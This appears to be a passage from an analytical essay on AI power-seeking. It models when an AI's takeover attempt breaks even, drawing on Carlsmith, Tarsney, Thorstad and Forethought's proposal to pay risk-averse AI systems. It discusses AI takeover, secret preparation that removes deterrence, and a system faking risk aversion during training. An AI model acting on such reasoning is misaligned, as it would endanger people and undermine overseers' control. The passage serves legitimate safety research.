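Without risk, the three agents look the same. At a 90% chance of success, almost nine in ten goals still favour the attempt if there is only one benign outcome, but practically none do if there are 100. This is because the best of 100 benign outcomes is worth 0.99 on average, while a 90% chance of even a perfect outcome is worth only 0.9. Fewer than three goals in 100,000 value all 100 benign outcomes at less than 0.9.

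Adding outcomes that are available through power hardly raises prevalence at a given risk. Since m/(k + m) can't exceed 1, prevalence at a chance of success q can't exceed q^k. If an agent had 100 benign outcomes and a million times as many outcomes available through power as in the table, prevalence at a 90% chance of success would still be 0.003%. Among goals that favour power, the share with a break-even chance below x is x^k, so the median break-even chance doesn't depend on m.

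Turner and colleagues suggest that more complex environments probably have more pronounced power-seeking incentives. If complexity mainly adds to what an agent can do with power, prevalence rises, as they expect. But if it adds benign outcomes in the same proportion, as it does from one row of the table to the next, prevalence stays at 99% while the average gain falls from 0.49 to 0.01, because an agent that doesn't seize power also has more outcomes to choose from.

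### Agents that are hard to please

The agents in the table are fairly easy to satisfy, because a typical outcome is worth half as much to them as the best conceivable one. We can make them harder to satisfy by raising every utility to a power a. If a is 100, an outcome previously worth 0.99 is now worth about 0.37, and one previously worth 0.9 is worth almost nothing. Fewer than 1% of outcomes are then worth more than half the maximum.

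This is more than a change of unit. It keeps the outcomes in the same order but changes the spacing between them, which affects how the agent gambles. The agent now makes the attempt if qS^a is greater than B^a, where S and B are the original utilities. Taking the a-th root of both sides gives q^(1/a) × S > B. This is the old condition with q^(1/a) in place of q, so

prevalence at success chance q = q^(k/a) × m / (k + m)

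The average gain changes too. Since the average of S^k was m/(m + k), the average of S^a is m/(m + a), and the average of B^a is k/(k + a). For the agent with 100 benign outcomes and 9,900 that require power, the results are as follows:

| Power to which utilities are raised (a) | Average value of a single outcome | Prevalence without risk | Average gain | Prevalence at a 90% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
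| 1 | 0.5 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.003% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 99% | 0.09 | 35% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.49 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 99% | 0.82 | 98% |

When a is 100, the average gain and the prevalences are exactly the same as for the original agent with one benign outcome. Only the ratios k/a and m/a matter once there is a risk of failure, so having a hundred times as many options offsets being a hundred times as hard to please. Conversely, if a is 1/10, a typical outcome is worth 0.91, and even an agent with a single benign outcome becomes cautious. Its prevalence at a 90% chance of success falls from 89% to 35%.

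Each goal's ranking of the outcomes is the same in all four rows. Someone who knew all these rankings could calculate that 99% of goals favour a risk-free seizure, but could not tell whether 0.003% or 98% would still favour it at a 90% chance of success.

### Why no ranking by power fits every agent

Tarsney's fifth proposition proves that no ranking of all possible situations by power can guarantee that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of any two. He explains this result using the contrast between agents that are easy and hard to please. Even a measure that seems reasonable will fail to predict, for some pairs of situations, which one a random agent is more likely to choose. An example is to take every set of outcomes, find the highest probability the agent could give it, and average the results.

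His proof needs only two options, a veto and a boost. With ten possible outcomes, the veto lets the agent rule out one outcome and gives each of the other nine a probability of 1/9. The boost lets the agent choose one outcome to have a probability of 1/4, while each of the other nine has 1/12.

The easiest agent to please values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0. Using the veto to rule out the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1. With the boost, the bad outcome keeps a probability of 1/12, so the agent gets only 11/12. The hardest agent to please values one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0. The boost gives it 1/4 and the veto only 1/9. Tarsney's assumptions about random goals allow nearly all agents to be easy to please, in which case nearly all will choose the veto, or nearly all to be hard to please, in which case nearly all will choose the boost.

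Tarsney observes that an agent that values all but a few outcomes about equally will mainly want control over those few. An agent that values half the outcomes at almost 1 and half at almost 0 will want to make sure it gets one from the better half, but won't much care which.

In the toy model, making agents harder to please did not change the prevalence of power-seeking when there was no risk. Both options there deliver a certain outcome, so an agent only needs to rank the outcomes to choose between them. Tarsney's veto and boost are both gambles, so the choice also depends on how much better the agent considers one outcome than another. A realistic attempt to seize power is also a gamble because it may fail, so how hard an agent is to please can determine whether it makes the attempt.

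Tarsney leaves the calculation for such risky attempts to future research, and says that the challenge is to find well-motivated assumptions about the distribution of utilities and about the costs and risks. The toy model illustrates this difficulty, since its assumptions are merely convenient and changing the parameter a alone moves the answer from practically no goals to practically all of them. Nobody can give a reliable figure until there is evidence of how hard to please AI systems are likely to be and how much they could get by benign means.

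### How much the other assumptions matter

In the model, failure is as bad as the worst possible outcome. Suppose instead that a failed attempt has some arbitrary result, whose value is another random number between 0 and 1. With the original uniform utilities, prevalence at a 90% chance of success rises from 89% to 94% for the agent with one benign outcome, from 35% to 62% for the agent with ten, and from 0.003% to about 10% for the agent with 100. If failure returned the agent to its best benign alternative, prevalence would be 99% for all three at any chance of success above zero.

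Whether a successful agent can still choose the benign outcomes matters less. If it can, a risk-free seizure never makes it worse off. But no agent would take a risk to get something it could have had without seizing power, so the prevalences at 99% and 90% do not change, and the average gains are the same to two decimal places.

A more serious limitation is that, in the model, power gives an agent more outcomes to choose from, but these are just as likely to be poor as benign outcomes are. Real power might let an agent achieve things it values more than anything it could get peacefully. If benign outcomes could be worth at most 0.5 and everything else stayed the same, nearly every goal would favour an attempt to gain power that had a 90% chance of success, even with 100 benign outcomes to choose from. Whether power offers something that much better depends on the content of the goal.

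The model also gives every goal the same chance of success, and it omits what Carlsmith calls inhibitions, meaning any aversion to the acts that seizing power would require. Finally, it assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, although real outcomes often resemble each other. If the 100 benign outcomes were ten groups of ten equivalent ones, and the 9,900 that require power also came in groups of ten equivalent ones, the agent would behave like the one with ten benign outcomes. Prevalence at a 90% chance of success would then be 35% instead of 0.003%.

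### Dreamland

Thorstad also bases an objection on resemblance between outcomes. He proposes replacing the single shutdown state in Turner and colleagues' model with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the same theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

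If this prediction is correct, teaching AI systems about Dreamland would be an easy way to make them safe. Thorstad is more sympathetic to the reply that a sophisticated agent would notice that the states are similar and value them similarly. But then we can predict little about what the agent will do from the number of states in Dreamland, and the argument that most goals favour avoiding shutdown relied on that kind of count.

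Most goals can favour seeking power even when none of them gains much by it. Suppose an agent can count sheep in one particular way or enter a network that offers 99 other ways. It values all 100 ways at between 0.500 and 0.501, in random order. For 99% of such agents, the favourite way is in the network, but none of them gains more than 0.001 by entering. A 0.2% risk of ending up with nothing would be enough to deter them all from entering.

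Suppose the agent can stay outside and deliver coffee, which it values at 1. Even if Dreamland has a million states, all worth between 0.500 and 0.501, the agent gains at least 0.499 by staying outside. But if we shuffle all these values, including the 1, among the states, all but about one in a million of the variants favour Dreamland, because the 1 almost always lands on one of its states. In each of those variants, the agent values one particular Dreamland state about twice as much as any other. Such goals are possible, but we have no reason to expect a million of them for every agent that wants to deliver coffee.

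Thorstad's objection therefore succeeds against arguments that rely only on the number of options. One such argument is that survival is almost always better than shutdown because it leaves an agent many more things to do. Many of those things may be equivalent for the agent's goal. But the objection doesn't show that the gain from avoiding shutdown is small. The coffee-delivering agent has only one thing to do outside Dreamland, yet it would accept an almost 50% risk of failure to stay out if a failed attempt were worth 0.

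## Why some goals gain much more than others: diminishing returns and time horizons

In the toy model, power added items to a list of unrelated outcomes with random values. In practice, much of what power provides is more of the same few resources, such as money, computing power, energy and matter. How much a goal gains from a takeover depends largely on how much additional resources would advance it and how soon they are needed.

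### Linear and saturating goals

Let x be the share of the world's resources that an agent controls, from 0 to 1. A goal is linear in resources if every further unit is worth as much to it as the last, so that u(x) = x. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has such a goal if each extra tonne of metal always makes the same number of paperclips. A goal saturates if resources beyond some amount add almost nothing. A simple formula for this is

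u(x) = x / (x + h)

where h is the share of resources at which the goal is half achieved, since h/(h + h) = 1/2. If h is 0.001, a thousandth of the world's resources takes the agent halfway to the maximum of 1, and 1% takes it 91% of the way.

Suppose the best benign alternative gives the agent 1% of all resources, a successful takeover gives it everything, and a failed attempt leaves it with nothing. Since failure is worth 0, the break-even chance is the value of the benign alternative divided by the value of success:

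| Goal | Value of 1% of resources | Value of all resources | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 | 1 | 1% |
| Saturating, h = 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 10% |
| Saturating, h = 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.990 | 50.5% |
| Saturating, h = 0.001 | 0.909 | 0.999 | 91% |
| Saturating, h = 0.0001 | 0.990 | 0.9999 | 99% |

All five goals favour a takeover that can't fail. But an agent with the linear goal would accept up to a 99% risk of failure, while an agent with the last goal would accept at most 1%.

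A saturating goal can still take a lot of resources to satisfy. If an agent is half satisfied with a tenth of the world's resources, 1% does little for it, and a takeover attempt breaks even at only a 10% chance of success. Returns can also increase. An agent that wants to build something requiring at least half of the world's resources has no use for 1%, so it would attempt a takeover at any chance of success above zero.

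### Diminishing returns as risk aversion

An agent is risk-averse in resources if it prefers a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average. An agent with a linear goal is indifferent between half of the world's resources and a coin toss for all or none of them. If the goal saturates with h = 0.001, the coin toss is worth about 0.4995, the same as a guaranteed share of just under 0.1% of the world's resources.

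The agent's caution comes entirely from the falling value of further resources. It still maximises expected utility and doesn't need to fear uncertainty itself. The value of further resources may even fall for reasons outside the agent's final goal. An agent that values every paperclip equally will be risk-averse in resources if paperclips become harder to make as it uses up the best ore.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, uses a different curve of the same general shape:

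u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the agent's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future income, and α sets how quickly the value of further money falls. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the agent's choices between gambles don't depend on how much it already has. With α at 0.01, it prefers $40 for certain to a coin toss for $100. Since its utility can't exceed 1, a coin toss for the entire universe has an expected utility of at most 0.5, slightly less than the utility of $70 for certain.

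If α is 10,000 times smaller, the agent looks almost risk-neutral in everyday choices. Forethought calculates that it would be roughly indifferent between $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,001. But it would accept about $700,000 instead of a 50% chance of the universe.

### How much extra certainty is worth

A common and correct objection is that an easily satisfied agent still has a reason to take over, because more power makes it more likely to achieve its goal. The usual example is Bostrom's AI system that takes over the world to make sure it has produced at least one paperclip. But, as with the coffee robot, even perfect security can raise the agent's chance of success by no more than the chance that the peaceful route fails. If the agent is 99% likely to make its paperclip peacefully, and a failed takeover would ruin its chances, a takeover improves its odds only if it is more than 99% likely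 to succeed. If the agent instead expects a 40% chance that its overseers will shut it down first, then even though it needs very little metal, a takeover improves its odds if it is more than 60% likely to succeed.

An easily satisfied agent is not always easy to deter, because it may also lose very little if a takeover fails. If the paperclip is probably already in a drawer, a failed takeover might reduce the agent's chance of having achieved its goal only from 99% to 98%, which lowers the break-even chance of success to 50%.

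### Time to take power and time to use it

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith makes an "adequate time horizon" one of the conditions for dangerous power-seeking. The agent must care about consequences far enough ahead that it has time to gain power and use it for its goal. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hacking into extra computers, but it may not have time. His earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, applies the same point to fetching coffee. If the coffee has to arrive within five minutes and a takeover would take longer, seizing power won't help the agent deliver it on time.

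Many agents have no fixed deadline but care less about later results. We can represent this by a yearly discount factor, the value of a result next year relative to the same result now. Suppose the agent has to give up its benign 1% as soon as it begins the attempt, and a successful takeover yields nothing for ten years. With a discount factor of 0.9, the result is worth 0.9^10, or about 0.35, of its full value. For a linear goal, the break-even chance of success is then 0.01/0.35, or about 3%. With a factor of 0.5, the result is worth less than 0.001 of its full value, so even a takeover certain to succeed is worse than the benign alternative.

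| Yearly discount factor | Break-even chance, linear goal | Break-even chance, saturating goal (h = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 1.01% | 92% |
| 0.99 | 1.1% | Never worthwhile |
| 0.9 | 2.9% | Never worthwhile |
| 0.5 | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

An agent with the linear goal has to be very impatient to be deterred from seeking power, because success is worth a hundred times as much to it as the alternative. An agent with the saturating goal has so little to gain that it is deterred even if it discounts future value by only 1% a year.

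This protection weakens if takeovers become faster. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a linear goal, the break-even chance is 32% if the payoff comes after five years and 2% if it comes after one. The protection disappears if the agent can prepare secretly while continuing to enjoy the benign alternative, because it then gives up nothing while it waits. When it is ready to act, it compares 1% from then on with a chance of everything from then on, and discounting for the years of waiting reduces the value of both equally. The break-even chance is therefore again 1% for the linear goal and 91% for the saturating one, whatever the discount factor.

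Carlsmith sees no strong commercial argument for building AI systems that care about the unlimited future, and thinks many useful tasks are too short to encourage large-scale power-seeking. Other tasks, such as helping a company grow over five years or managing a retirement portfolio, require planning further ahead. A system might also come to care about the unlimited future by accident, for example by interpreting harmlessness as a duty to minimise harm even in the distant future.

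### Agents with more than one goal

A second goal can make a takeover less attractive. In an earlier essay, Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to spend the next week with their family and also to make one paperclip. Taking over the world would make the paperclip more certain but would require a month of hacking and construction away from home, so staying home is clearly the better choice.

But a second goal can also make a cautious agent reckless. Suppose an agent has the saturating goal with α = 0.01 and also values money linearly, though so weakly that a billion dollars adds only as much as completely satisfying the first goal:

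u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w) + w/1,000,000,000

The linear part has almost no effect on small gambles. The agent takes $40 over a coin toss for $100, just as it would without the linear part. Now suppose the benign alternative is $1,000 for certain, and a failed takeover leaves the agent with nothing. With the saturating part alone, the break-even chance would be above 99.99% for any prize. With both parts, it is 99.9% if the takeover is worth $1 million, 50% if it is worth $1 billion and 0.1% if it is worth $1 trillion. We would have to offer the agent about half a trillion dollars to give up a 50% chance of winning the trillion, as if its goal were purely linear.

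The saturating part contributes at most 1, while the linear part keeps growing with the prize. Forethought makes the same point about any unbounded utility function. Some prize is large enough to make the agent rebel, however much we offer it to cooperate and however poor its odds of success. A trained system with a hundred modest goals and one unlimited one may therefore behave modestly until it has a chance at something enormous.

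### Paying AI systems to cooperate

Several writers have recently suggested making deals with misaligned AI systems, meaning systems whose goals differ from what their developers intended. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey et al., 2026) lists more than half a dozen such proposals, including Alex Mallen's case for satiating preferences that take little to satisfy. Forethought's paper sets out a detailed version, in which developers would still try to give AI systems good goals but would also train them to be risk-averse in resources, in case the attempt failed. Developers would then pay the systems for their work and let them spend the money largely as they liked.

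The calculation starts with a system that thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that failure would leave it with nothing. If its goal is linear, outbidding the rebellion would take more than half of the universe, even if it fully trusted the offer. Such a payment would be ruinous and hard to believe, and might help the system seize the rest. Suppose instead that its goal has the curve above with α = 0.01, and that it puts the chance of actually being paid at only 51%. Rebellion is worth at most 0.5, so it prefers a payment of x dollars when

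0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which holds for any payment above about $393. Forethought rounds this up to $394 and calculates that a wage of about 10 cents a day would have the same present value if the system discounts future payments at 10% a year. If α is 10,000 times smaller, the required sum is about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which might still be worth paying for the work of a very capable system.

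A large enough payment can prevent rebellion whenever the system thinks it is more likely to be paid for cooperating than to succeed in rebelling. Whether such a payment exists depends on the difference between these two probabilities and hardly at all on how much the system would gain by rebelling, so the proposal depends heavily on a record of kept promises.

A system can be too risk-averse. Forethought compares a 51% chance of earning $394 through honest work with a 99% chance of getting $10 by stealing. The system with α = 0.01 does the work, but one with a much larger α steals, because it cares almost entirely about the probability of getting something. The proposal also doesn't require a system to be cautious with its employer's money. Traders can be risk-averse about their own wealth, but hedge funds pay them in ways that encourage them to take more risks with the fund's money.

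The suggested training methods range from describing risk aversion in a model's written principles to offering it real gambles and letting it spend the winnings. Forethought prefers real resources to points because a system might come to want points and also value paperclips linearly, in which case even the maximum number of points wouldn't deter it from rebelling. It argues that if training makes a system risk-averse with actual money, the system's goals as a whole must fit that behaviour, at least if it is rational and knows what money can buy. The agent with two goals shows a gap in this argument, because its behaviour fits training on small sums almost perfectly, and only gambles large enough for the linear part of its goals to matter could reveal that part.

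### Does caution survive higher stakes?

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B to make risk-averse choices when the stakes were low, then tested whether it stayed cautious in hypothetical gambles with astronomically large prizes. Before training, it chose the safe "Cooperate" option in these gambles about 2% of the time. Training on worked examples raised this to around 70%, as did a variant that included questions with tied best answers. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52%, and adjusting the model's internal activations while it ran raised it to 39%. Thornley is an author of both this study and Dhoot and colleagues' paper.

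The learned caution carried over at least partially across 98 orders of magnitude, which is encouraging because nobody can safely train it at full scale. But Zhang and colleagues conclude that it isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. A model that cooperated 70% of the time, with each decision independent, would cooperate ten times in a row less than 3% of the time.

Dhoot and colleagues tried to teach four models risk aversion as a character trait. They wrote first-person descriptions such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", together with the curve for α = 0.01, and trained the models to behave as if such a description were always in their instructions. The main test used two-option menus with numerical probabilities, and the training material contained none of these. The models still became substantially more risk-averse, although the two Gemma models adopted the trait more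 fully than the two Qwen models.

They then changed how the decision appeared, for example by embedding it in a longer piece of work or requiring the model to act through a software tool. On these tests, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained directly on the original format. For the Gemma models, the direct methods did as well or better. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to check whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

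As an unintended result, all four models became more likely to express a preference for sooner rewards. If this reflected a real change in their goals, it would weaken the incentive for slow, resource-intensive takeovers. It would also make delayed payments less effective, and Forethought relies on those for work that nobody can evaluate straight away. If payment comes after five years, the $394 offer has to grow to about $633 at a 10% yearly discount rate. With a yearly discount factor of 0.5, it has to grow to about $12,600, which is still cheap.

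Ordinary training may already make AI systems more risk-averse. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that training them to be helpful, harmless and honest systematically made them more cautious in economic tasks. This is weak evidence about takeovers, since an agent can be cautious with ordinary sums and still take a large risk to gain control of the world.

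### Objections to risk-averse AI

The most serious objection is that a system might fake risk aversion. If it already has an ambitious goal and understands that it is in training, it can choose the $40 now and rebel later. Forethought accepts that training could produce such a system, but expects systems to learn risk aversion quickly, perhaps before they can deceive their trainers. It cites an experiment in which 32 training examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. The experiment shows how easily training can change a model's answers, but a system faking caution would give the same answers.

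Payment also stops working once a system is more confident of taking over than of being paid. Forethought replies that less powerful systems will probably come first, and that developers could pay those systems to reveal their real goals or do safety research. Such deals may well be worthwhile, but handling the most powerful systems would still depend on what that research achieves.

Outsiders could try to bribe the same systems. A saturating goal helps prevent this, because a larger bribe can't make up for a less credible promise. If a system thinks its developer is 51% likely to pay it $394, it will refuse an outsider's offer of the whole universe if it thinks the outsider is no more than 50% likely to keep its promise.

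A less obvious difficulty is that the proposed curve levels off for gains but falls ever more steeply for losses. Forethought imagines a system that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones, and applies the curve to the number of blue minus the number of red. A world with 2,000 red paperclips and no blue ones has a utility of about −485 million, while no number of blue ones can be worth more than 1. The system would give up a near-certainty of unlimited blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of that world. If it cared about human welfare in the same way, it might refuse useful instructions that carried a tiny risk of disaster, or even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. Forethought replies that the system would often still obey, because it could use its payment to soften a disaster. If it were 90% sure that it could still spend its pay in a disaster, it would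 tolerate instructions that made a disaster about ten times as likely. The paper nevertheless advises developers not to combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of unconstrained welfare maximisation.

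## The decision to attempt a takeover, factor by factor

So far, the break-even chance has depended on three values: S for a successful seizure, B for the best benign alternative and F for a failed attempt. These leave out that an agent may dislike what it would have to do to win, such as lying to people or breaking into computers, however much it wants the outcome. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* includes this dislike among five factors that determine whether attempting a takeover makes sense from an AI system's own point of view.

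| Carlsmith's factor | What it measures | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction without takeover | How much the agent values the best benign alternative | B |
| Ambition | How much it values having taken over | S |
| Inhibition | How much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way to success | I |
| Chance of success | How likely it thinks its best takeover plan is to work | q |
| Aversion to failure | How much it dislikes trying and failing (the stronger the aversion, the lower F) | F |

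In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith illustrates the factors with an employee who is thinking of hacking into her company's payment system. She would keep her job and salary if she decided against it. She thinks the hack would give her an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to move abroad and live under a false name. Her ambition is how much she wants $10 million as a fugitive, which may be much less than she would want it at home. She would also have to lie and steal, and if she failed, the police might catch her.

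### One inequality

Carlsmith defines inhibition by what the agent has to do in the cases where the attempt succeeds, so we can subtract I from S in the earlier formula. The agent prefers the attempt when

q(S − I) + (1 − q)F > B

and, as long as success is still better than failure after subtracting I, this gives

q > (B − F) / (S − I − F)

The table applies this to two agents. Both value success at 1 and failure at 0, but one is nearly satisfied with its best benign alternative, while the other gets little from its own.

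| Inhibition (I) | Break-even chance if B = 0.95 | Break-even chance if B = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 10% |
| 0.04 | 99% | 10.4% |
| 0.06 | No chance is high enough | 10.6% |
| 0.5 | No chance is high enough | 20% |
| 0.91 | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |

An inhibition larger than S − B, the gain from a takeover, rules out the attempt completely. The satisfied agent gains only 0.05, so a mild distaste for lying could stop it even if it were certain to win. The dissatisfied agent gains 0.9, so the same distaste hardly affects it.

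An agent may have done things it dislikes even if its takeover fails. If the penalty I applies whether or not it succeeds, the condition becomes q > (B + I − F) / (S − F). This makes little difference to the satisfied agent. But with an inhibition of 0.5, the dissatisfied agent's break-even chance rises from 20% to 60%, because it now has to do something it hates for a gain it may not get. An inhibition against the first steps of a takeover therefore deters an ambitious agent more than one against the last steps.

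Treating an inhibition as a finite number implies that a large enough prize can outweigh it. Some people wouldn't kill an innocent person for any amount of money, and an AI system could have similar prohibitions. In that case I is infinite and the rest of the calculation is irrelevant. Carlsmith distinguishes inhibitions that an agent endorses, such as a commitment to honesty, from those it would remove if it could, as a person might remove a phobia they considered irrational. Inhibitions the agent doesn't endorse offer less protection if it can alter itself or influence the design of its successors.

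### Changing the factors

Developers can try to influence an AI system's motivations, its options or both. Carlsmith thinks discussions of AI safety focus too much on the extremes of trusting a system with unlimited power, or assuming the worst about its motivations and making sure it can't succeed. He compares influencing both to preventing crime, which societies do by making crime difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

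The formula shows how one measure can substitute for another. With B at 0.95 and no inhibition, an agent accepts a risk of failure of up to 5%. Developers could halve this to 2.5% by raising B to 0.975, perhaps by giving the system more of what it wants. They could also halve it by lowering F from 0 to −1, which would make failure much worse for the system. Carlsmith says there may be moral reasons to give the system more of what it wants, but urges great caution about making failure worse for it, on ethical and practical grounds.

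The agent also has to think of taking over before it can weigh the factors. Someone buying coffee for a friend doesn't consider conquering the world to make sure of getting it, and would reject the plan if they did. But *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* also describes a sociopath who would happily rob an elderly neighbour but hasn't thought of it. A commenter on the essay suggests giving AI systems low reward in training whenever they consider or pursue undesirable power-seeking, so that even very capable ones might not consider takeovers when searching for plans. Such training would be redundant for an agent like the coffee buyer. If the agent were like the sociopath, safety would depend on it continuing to overlook something it would like, which Carlsmith considers more worrying to rely on in a superintelligent system.

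### Which takeover, and with whom?

An agent's ambition depends on the takeover available to it. Carlsmith imagines someone who would like to be handed a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but could only conquer it by destroying it with nuclear weapons. Even if they didn't object to killing, they would end up ruling a wasteland. For an AI system that needs power stations, chip factories and people to run them, a war that destroyed these might make S lower than B.

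An AI system that needs help from others with different goals will have to share the proceeds of a takeover. How much this deters it depends on how quickly extra resources lose value for its goal. Suppose ten systems would split the world equally, and each could have 1% of it peacefully. For a goal that is linear in resources, sharing raises the break-even chance of success from 1% to 10%. For the goal that is half achieved with a thousandth of the world's resources, sharing raises it only from 91% to 92%, because a tenth of the world is almost as good as all of it.

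Some agents may want power, but not enough to destroy everyone in their way. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, discusses this objection from a critic, Rory Svarc, using nation-states as an example. A state that seeks power needn't wipe out all its competitors, partly because it may place at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere. In the inequality, this concern lowers S if a world without those people is worth less to the agent, or raises I if the agent objects to killing them.

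The chance of success is the agent's own estimate, which Carlsmith assumes is reasonably accurate. If it isn't, the formula predicts whether the agent will attempt a takeover but not whether it will benefit. An agent with a B of 0.95 that believes it has a 99% chance will make the attempt, even if the real chance is 90% and it would do better by staying peaceful. Weak incentives therefore protect people less against overconfident systems.

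### When takeover is nearly free

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* uses the five factors to reconstruct what Carlsmith regards as the classic argument for existential risk from AI. He finds versions of it, not always fully spelled out, in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and in much of the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject. In outline, it goes as follows:

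1. People will build AI systems that make and carry out plans, and that care about results far enough ahead for power to be useful.
2. Some of these systems will be capable enough to take over very easily, with success almost guaranteed and many methods to choose from.
3. Most motivations that such a system could have will favour the results of a successful takeover, at least slightly, over the best benign alternative.
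4. Because there are so many methods, the system will find one that its inhibitions don't rule out.
5. Because success is so likely, its aversion to failure won't matter.
6. The system will therefore choose to take over.

The fourth step removes I from the inequality, and the fifth sets q to 1, which also removes F and leaves S > B. Results about "most goals" count the goals that meet this condition, which is why the classic argument seems to need only a count. If takeover has no downside, "at least some" ambition is enough, and the size of the gain doesn't matter.

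For the toy model's agent with 100 benign outcomes, a 1% risk of failure cuts the share of goals that favour a seizure from 99% to 36%. The share is 90% when the chance of success is 99.9%, and 98% when it is 99.99%. How easy a takeover must be to count as happening "very easily" therefore depends on how much the agent gains by it.

Carlsmith finds the situation extremely scary if the second step is right. He suspects that many people dismiss the risk of takeover because they doubt AI systems will ever be that capable, and that they would worry much more if they took the assumption seriously. But he doesn't think the third step follows from the first two, because a system may have other motivations that favour staying peaceful, or only destructive kinds of takeover may be available. Only a still more powerful system could guarantee itself a takeover without these drawbacks. He also borrows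 a point from Ben Garfinkel, another critic of the classic arguments, that most arrangements of car parts don't form a working car, but that is no reason to expect a particular car not to work. The risk depends on how much control people have over the motivations they select, which Carlsmith considers an open empirical question.

### A single paperclip

The third step requires very little ambition, as Bostrom's example of an AI system that wants just one paperclip shows. In Carlsmith's account, the system takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists and make others as back-ups. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, gives the reasoning for a system that wants ten paperclips. Once the system seems to have made them, it always gains more by becoming more certain that there are ten than by stopping.

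According to a passage quoted in *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, repeated tests would have steeply diminishing returns, but the agent would still continue testing, and acquiring resources for more tests, as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. The post argues that telling the agent to reach its goal with a probability below 1, such as 99%, would not fix this, because the agent could never be fully certain that it had reached 99% either.

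This reasoning shows that an agent with nothing else to do may never stop checking. But it only compares checking with doing nothing. To show that the agent will use force, it would have to compare a takeover with the best benign alternative, which is to keep checking peacefully.

If the agent is already 99.9% sure that its paperclip exists, and would lose it in a failed takeover, it needs more than a 99.9% chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile. Carlsmith considers a 1% chance that its overseers shut it down and destroy the paperclip. Attempting a takeover would then lower the chance that the paperclip exists from 99.9% to at most 99%. The agent would lose at least 0.9 percentage points, when it could have gained at most 0.1.

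Peaceful checking makes the attempt even less attractive. If each recount removes nine tenths of the agent's remaining doubt, one more recount raises the break-even chance to 99.99% and a second raises it to 99.999%. This doesn't protect people if takeover is free, because then even a one-in-a-billion doubt would be enough to justify the attempt. Carlsmith thinks the silliness of the example indicates how free Bostrom imagines takeover to be. A summary of the same chapter on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) makes the assumption explicit. It describes an AI system with a "decisive strategic advantage" over all other intelligences, so powerful that even a minor error in specifying its goals could end in disaster.

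### Absolute power

Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. His results about power often yield no prediction, because one real option seldom includes everything another offers. The exception is absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation can be better for an expected-utility maximiser, whatever its goal, because an agent with absolute power can choose its favourite outcome.

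No agent is likely to have absolute power in this strict sense. But Tarsney argues that being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would be nearly as attractive, because a small change in what an agent can achieve makes only a small difference to its expected utility. He concludes that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting AI systems' behaviour when they have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. They might accept large sacrifices or risks to get it if the alternative left them with very little influence.

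His condition about the alternative matters because absolute power fixes only the value of success. If we score outcomes from 0 to 1, S is 1 for every goal, and the gain over the alternative is 1 − B. Suppose an agent faces ten equally likely outcomes and has no control over which occurs. If it values nine of them at 1 and the last at 0, its expected utility is 0.9, and absolute power adds only 0.1. If it values one at 1 and the other nine at 0, absolute power adds 0.9. Both agents want absolute power, but when failure is worth 0, the first needs more than a 90% chance of success to attempt a takeover, while the second needs only more than 10%.

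Tarsney contrasts this with a complex world of many powerful agents, much like the human world today. Even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power, and seeking power is usually very risky and rules out other attractive options, such as a quiet and carefree private life. He thinks that if AI systems live in such a world, we may learn relatively little about their behaviour from convergence. Of the five factors, S and q are lower in that world and B is higher.

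### A model in which seizing resources cannot fail

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, state the case for seizing resources mathematically. They divide the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent distributes its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. Some actions require resources, and some produce them. The agent scores the final state of each region and chooses the strategy that gives the highest total score. Humans live in one of the regions. The agent is indifferent to a region if it gives all possible states of that region the same score.

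Their results depend on what they call a cheap lunch, a series of actions in a region that may tie up some resources for a time but eventually returns them all and yields something extra. Solar panels are their example, since making them takes energy that the panels later replace. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with.

The first theorem is that if a cheap lunch is compatible with one of the agent's optimal strategies, and the agent is indifferent to the region, then at least one optimal strategy extracts resources there. The agent could still do equally well by leaving the region alone. The second theorem is that if the region's resources let the agent achieve even slightly more elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.

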